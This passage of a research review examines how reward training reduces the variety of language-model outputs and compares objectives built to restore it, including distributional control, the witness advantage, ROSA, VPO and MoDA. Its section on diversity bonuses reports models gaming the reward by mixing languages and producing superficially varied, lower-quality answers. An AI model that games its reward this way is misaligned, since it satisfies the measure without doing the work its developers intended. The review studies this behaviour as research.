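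The most direct test is an experiment in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), in which 38 hired writers produced 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

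The average similarity between the main points of essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The sentences people wrote themselves did not become more alike, so the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed.

This result fits the view that training on preferences narrows a model's outputs and that the narrowness passes into people's work. But InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment shows the combined effect of both. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers could randomly assign writers to versions of one model from before and after reward training, matched for quality.

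Some of the similarity goes back to pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested four models from the Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 families on the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts. Responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and RLVR added only a little. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt or language, but the model still favored one comparison for each of those topics.

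Next, they added one metaphor about each topic to the training examples. When it used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison's share was only 1% to 12%. A single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect. But five to seven copies of an implausible time metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, so Fortier and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference from pretraining but not introduce a new one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work that traced one open model's tendency to write stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training.

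Models from different companies could prefer the same comparisons because they were pretrained on much the same web text or learned from the same teacher model. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open. None of these studies measures whether reward training makes different models more alike, as opposed to making each model's own outputs more repetitive.

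The Copenhagen results also count against a simple link between rewards and homogenization. The variety of models' claims rose while developers were adding new kinds of reward training, such as RLVR. Other parts of training changed too, so rewards may still have reduced variety, but the other changes outweighed any such reduction.

### Whether the effects are small or reversible

The measured effects on people are modest. A difference of a third of a standard deviation is hard to notice in any one work, and the text that Padmakumar and He's participants wrote themselves stayed varied. Writers also have some reason to avoid ideas that everyone else is using, so a market that rewards originality could correct part of the problem.

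Rewording the prompt is also an easy way to reduce some of the similarity between responses without retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompts. Of the two strongest, one told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the other told it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance.

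The results for names are more impressive. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models propose several sets of names for each story, and software then favored names it had seldom used before. This cut the chance of two characters sharing a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the most overused names was less effective because the models began to overuse others. The successful method needs a record of names used across stories, which a company that runs a writing service could keep but a user in a separate conversation can't.

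Other evidence suggests that similarity may outlast the use of AI. In a few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed, people's ideas remained more alike on later tasks done without AI. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied 740,249 hours of content and found that words characteristic of ChatGPT, such as "delve", were becoming more common in everyday conversation. People can pick up such words from each other without using a chatbot, though words also go out of fashion.

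Giving models access to search results increases the variety of their claims. In the Copenhagen study, it added about 660 effective claims per topic to an average of 940. But Wright and colleagues warn that this works only if people continue to write the pages that models search. If models write most of them, the search results could become as uniform as the models' own answers.

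## Training on groups of responses or on a target distribution

If fixed per-response rewards prevent training from specifying a distribution, an objective that depends on the whole distribution should succeed where they fail, even with the same model and algorithm. Some researchers have tested this by defining a target distribution and training a model to match it. Others sample a group of responses to one prompt and make each response's reward depend on the others. Success would show that changing the objective can give a model the desired distribution. It wouldn't prove that rewards caused the original loss of variety, because supervised fine-tuning can cause it too.

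### Rewards that change with the policy

Let F(π) be a smooth function of the model's probabilities, such as its entropy. A small training step that changes each probability by dπ(y) changes F by

dF = Σ F′(y) dπ(y), where F′(y) = ∂F/∂π(y)

The same step changes the expected value of a reward r by Σ r(y) dπ(y), so setting r(y) = F′(y) has the same effect as maximizing F directly for one small step. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore increase F as long as the program recomputes F′(y) whenever the policy changes.

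For a fair coin, one can use F = −(π(H) − ½)² − (π(T) − ½)². Its derivative is 2(½ − π(y)), which gives these rewards:

| Current probability of heads | Reward for heads | Reward for tails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.4 | −0.4 |

If the program kept using the rewards in the first row, they would be ordinary fixed rewards, and the model would end up always answering tails. Recomputing the rewards means they stop favoring tails once the model answers heads and tails equally often.

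The derivative of entropy with respect to π(y) is −log π(y) − 1. Changes in probability add up to zero, so the constant has no effect and the reward is −log π(y). With natural logarithms, a model that answers heads 85% of the time receives a reward of 0.16 for heads and 1.90 for tails. Adding this reward, with weight τ, to an ordinary reward has the same effect as an entropy bonus. The KL penalty likewise adds the term −β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Inverse probability scaling corresponds to F = Σ r(y) log π(y).

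The principle also covers fairness across users, but the program then has to compare prompts. In the earlier example, John gets the better-paid list of careers 73% of the time and Amanda gets it 27% of the time. If F is −(g₁ − g₂)², where g₁ and g₂ are those two rates, the reward is −0.92 for giving the list to John and +0.92 for giving it to Amanda.

Estimating F′ is the hard part in practice. A model can compute the probability of one complete text, but it can't easily add up the probabilities of the many texts that express the same answer or idea. A program can instead sample a group of responses and count how often each answer appears.

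### Distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of the biographies a model wrote to be about women. They began with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women.

Many distributions meet the 50% requirement, including one that alternates between two texts. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to the original model a in KL divergence. It has the form

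p(y) ∝ a(y) exp(λ φ(y))

where φ(y) is 1 for a woman's biography and 0 otherwise. This is the optimum for a fixed bonus λ with a KL penalty of β = 1, so the same difficulty arises of finding the right bonus. Khalifa and colleagues have the program find it. They sample many texts from the original model, weight each by exp(λ φ(y)), and adjust λ until the weighted share of women's biographies is close to the target. To go from 7.4% to 50%, λ must be about 2.5, which makes each woman's biography count 12.5 times as much as a man's.

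The formula for p can be used to compare two texts but not to generate one token by token, so the last step is to train a model to approximate p. The program samples texts from a proposal model, which is initially the original model. It weights each text by its probability under p divided by its probability under the proposal, and trains the new model to imitate the texts in proportion to their weights. Whenever the new model is closer to p than the proposal is, it becomes the next proposal. Once 35.6% of the proposal's biographies are about women, a woman's biography gets only 1.8 times the weight of a man's, if nothing else about the texts changes. Training minimizes the same kind of loss as pretraining, but with p in place of the data.

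The share of women rose from 7.4% to 35.6% (36.7% in the paper's table of results), still well short of 50%. The target distribution itself may explain part of the gap, because the researchers stopped adjusting λ once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a single share to miss by up to 10 percentage points. In another experiment, they set targets for four professions at once. Science rose from 1.5% to 20.3% and art from 10.0% to 31.6%, against targets of 40% each, while business and sports ended within 2 percentage points of their 10% targets.

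A comparison on a pointwise task tests the structural argument more directly. The task was to write very positive text, and one baseline used the target's own formula, before normalization, as a fixed reward. All 10,000 samples from that model were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" With an ordinary reward and a KL penalty, two texts made up 80% of the samples. The examples that the paper shows from distributional control each appeared once. The same formula therefore produced repetition when used as a reward and varied text when used as a target. However, the varied model met the requirement less reliably. Across 17 pointwise tasks, the average share of acceptable texts was still below 100% when training stopped.

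For problems with checkable answers, a natural target is the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) train towards it, according to Dymetman, a co-author. The usual reverse KL divergence from this target is infinite for any model that sometimes gives a wrong answer, so it can't guide training. The forward divergence from the target p to the model π, D(p ‖ π), is finite as long as the model sometimes gives each correct answer.

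In the three-answer example, the target is A 62.5% and B 37.5%. The reference model, which is wrong 20% of the time, has a forward divergence of 0.22 from the target (in natural logarithms). A model that is never wrong but answers A 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.07. The forward divergence can therefore be lower for a less accurate model that covers both answers. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter α. As α approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers dominates the penalty for wrong proportions among the correct ones. Adjusting α lets a developer choose between accuracy and coverage, but the target still has the reference model's proportions among the correct answers.

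### Scoring each response by what the group lacks

Arabi and colleagues ask whether GRPO can teach a model to follow a distribution stated in its prompt. GRPO samples a group of responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Comparing the group with the target and giving every response the same resulting score therefore produces no learning, because the subtraction leaves zero for every response. In a short trial, the gradient was zero at every step.

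Their solution, the witness advantage, gives a response x the reward

2(q(x) − p̂(x))

where q(x) is the target probability of its outcome and p̂(x) is the share of the *other* responses in the group with that outcome. It is an estimate of F′ when F is minus the squared distance between the model and the target.

Suppose the target is a fair coin and a group contains 6 heads and 2 tails. For each head, 5 of the other 7 responses are heads, so its reward is 2(½ − 5/7) = −0.43. For each tail, 1 of the other 7 responses is a tail, so its reward is 2(½ − 1/7) = +0.71. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward of −0.14, which leaves −0.29 for each head and +0.86 for each tail. If the group had 4 heads and 4 tails, all eight rewards would be +0.14, and subtracting the average would leave zero.

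Arabi and colleagues prove that, before this subtraction, the expected update exactly follows the slope of the squared distance. The subtraction adds a slight pull towards common outcomes, which matters only in small groups. By their formula, the optimum for a 70–30 target is about 73–27 with groups of 8 and 70.3–29.7 with groups of 64.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families of distributions, including biased coins, using groups of 64 responses. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. The table shows the median sampling error on three sets of targets, and accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions). The error is again the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, minus the amount a perfect sampler would show by chance. The first two columns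 leave out the Zipf family.

| Model | Trained targets | New parameters | New families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The supervised method computes the model's probability for every outcome and fits these probabilities to the target. It matched the first two sets more closely, so training on a distributional objective doesn't require reinforcement learning. It also damaged the model's other abilities, possibly because the run had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues note that an earlier, lighter version of the method reportedly did little damage.

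The witness advantage removed 36% of the error on families that the model had never seen. Choosing the best temperature for each target, with knowledge of the answer, removed 19%. The gain from the witness advantage was uneven. The error on one new family fell from 0.61 to 0.14, while another didn't improve. In a separate test, training on a single target removed 33% of the error across the new families, as much as training on 240 targets in the same prompt format. Most of that gain came from two families, and the model got worse on two others. Some of the average improvement therefore comes from better sampling in general, not from using the distribution in the prompt.

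Arabi and colleagues also made the shared group score usable by splitting 256 responses into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores. The error on the trained targets was the same after training as before. One reason is that even a perfect sampler gets an imperfect score from a finite group. Suppose one outcome has a 90% chance and 64 others share the remaining 10%. In groups of 64, a perfect sampler has an average error of 0.106, while a model that always gives the common outcome has an error of 0.100. The evidence against group scores is weaker on new families. They removed 25% to 31% of the error there, compared with 34% to 39% for the witness advantage, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped at every group size.

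Training with a plain entropy bonus and a reward for valid outcomes raised the error on the trained targets from 0.477 to 0.663, and on new parameters from 0.483 to 0.730. The bonus pushes the model towards an even spread, but matching a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time requires less randomness than the untrained model had. This run tested only one weight for the bonus, though no single weight would suit every target.

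The method worked better on simpler and more practical tasks. Arabi and colleagues trained the same model to draw colored balls from urns described in the prompt and to answer opinion questions in the proportions stated for a country. Sampling error on new prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.04 for the urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 for the opinions. When the prompts no longer stated the proportions and the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country, the error still fell from 0.31 to 0.11. MMLU accuracy dropped by 2.1 points. These results are good evidence that, for short answers with a known target, the obstacle was the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

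### Training for pass@k

Often nobody has a target distribution in mind but a program will check several attempts and keep the best. A developer can then train for pass@k itself. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the derivative of its pass@k with respect to p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

This is the weight on a problem's correct responses. With k = 8, it is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. Training therefore gives little weight to problems the model can already solve, which should counteract the fall in pass@k that ordinary reward training can cause. One way to compute the reward is to credit a correct response only if the other k − 1 attempts fail.

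This objective is nonlinear in the policy, but that doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that with a single known reward, at least one optimal policy still gives only one response. If the model can solve a problem every time with solution A, its pass@k is already perfect, so the objective doesn't encourage it to find solution B.

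The situation changes when the model can't tell which answer is right. In the earlier example, A is right for 70 of 100 indistinguishable questions and B for the other 30. If a is the probability of answering A, then

pass@2 = 0.7 [1 − (1 − a)²] + 0.3 [1 − a²]

which is highest at a = 0.7. Rewarding the better of two attempts makes the calibrated policy the unique optimum, although rewarding single attempts makes the model always answer A. The match depends on the number of attempts, however. With three attempts the best split is 60–40, and with eight it is 53–47.

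### Several rewards for a set of answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called ROSA, based on the idea that uncertainty about the reward makes variety worthwhile. The developer supplies several reward functions and a probability for each. The program samples a group of responses, finds the highest score under each reward function, and averages those scores. If each reward function accepts a different answer and all the functions are equally likely, the unique optimum for any group size above one is to give each answer equally often.

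Each response's reward is the amount by which the group's score would fall without it. Suppose a group contains two A's and a B, and there are two equally likely reward functions, one that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Removing one A doesn't change the group's score because the other A remains, so each A gets a reward of 0. Removing B lowers the score by 0.5, so B gets a reward of 0.5.

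In the earlier problem, where three approaches have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, the paper's formula for groups of two gives the first 67% of the attempts, the second 33% and the third none. A developer who used the method to represent opinions could therefore leave out a small minority's view entirely, even though that view has its own reward function. Larger groups of responses bring that view back but also make the shares more even than they are in the population.

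In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded correct mathematics solutions in four ranges of length. Ordinary training produced solutions mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. The developer had already chosen length as the property to vary.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues combine several rewards differently in Vector Policy Optimization (VPO). Many scores are sums of parts, such as a program's results on separate tests. Their model writes three answers in one response. The training program draws random sets of weights for the parts of the score, finds the highest-scoring answer under each set, and averages those highest scores. This reward depends on only one response, so a model that always writes the same varied list of answers can be optimal.

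The table shows the average score of the best of 30 answers for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The best-of-k column gives results for a version of pass@k training that works with partial scores.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Best-of-k training | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions combining several texts | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Chains of reasoning | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
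| Using software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |

Best-of-k training alone achieved most of VPO's gain over GRPO on two of the four tasks and slightly exceeded it on a third. On the mazes, the untrained model did better than every trained one, so VPO recovered only part of the performance lost in training. GRPO did better than VPO on a programming benchmark when the models had a single attempt. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried VPO on chat responses, the same response nearly always scored highest on all five parts of the score, and VPO did no better than training with ordinary rewards.

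### Diversity bonuses and how models exploit them

A simpler approach is to reward responses for being different from each other. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that such bonuses can rank poor policies above good ones. Suppose a response earns its ordinary reward multiplied by the chance that another response differs from it. A model that always gives the correct answer A earns 0. A model that gives A 30% of the time and a wrong answer 70% of the time earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average.

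*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to prevent this with a quality threshold. Its method, MoDA, samples six responses, each with a different role number in the prompt, such as "You are role 3". Because the prompts differ, the responses can differ even if the model is deterministic. A separate reward model scores their quality. Each response that reaches a threshold based on the original model's scores for the same prompt gets a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest other response. MARA also uses a threshold, but it rewards rarity under the reference model instead of difference from the other responses.

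When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 after. On a set of open-ended prompts, average embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Giving role numbers to the untrained model produced much less variety, so the role numbers alone do not explain the increase.

Models in the study also exploited diversity rewards. Training without a quality reward produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the roles. Some models mixed languages to make their responses look different, so MoDA penalizes changing language and excessive length.

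The threshold and penalties don't remove the problem. In the version that reasons before answering, embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the model named a different book in each of its six roles, but four had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title, and one was a recent crime novel, an odd choice for such a list. The responses' embeddings are further apart, but a reader might want a different kind of variety.

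### Choosing a target for open-ended text

Each of these methods can train a model toward a chosen kind of variety, but someone still has to make that choice and justify it. Arabi and colleagues take the proportions from the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues chose a target of 50% women, although a model that describes a particular historical profession accurately might need a different share. ROSA requires a probability for each reward function, and a diversity bonus requires a measure of difference.

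Counting outcomes also requires a finite list of them. Two stories are almost never identical, so in a group of 64 stories the witness advantage would find no repeats, even if all of them ended with the same wedding. Arabi and colleagues suggest replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity and using example responses as the target. A response would then earn

2 × (average similarity to the examples − average similarity to the rest of the group)

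If a tenth of the examples were sad stories and the model wrote none, sad stories would earn a high reward until they became common enough. This would let a developer specify a distribution of stories by collecting examples, without listing every kind. Arabi and colleagues haven't tested this method, and a model could exploit a poor measure of similarity as it exploits a diversity bonus.

Tests on larger models would also help. Arabi and colleagues trained only a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the largest model in the MoDA experiments had 9 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't seem to fix the sampling problem, because models with 3 to 8 billion parameters but without this training did slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model on new families of distributions. Larger models might learn to follow stated proportions more generally, but they might also be better at finding ways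 to look diverse.
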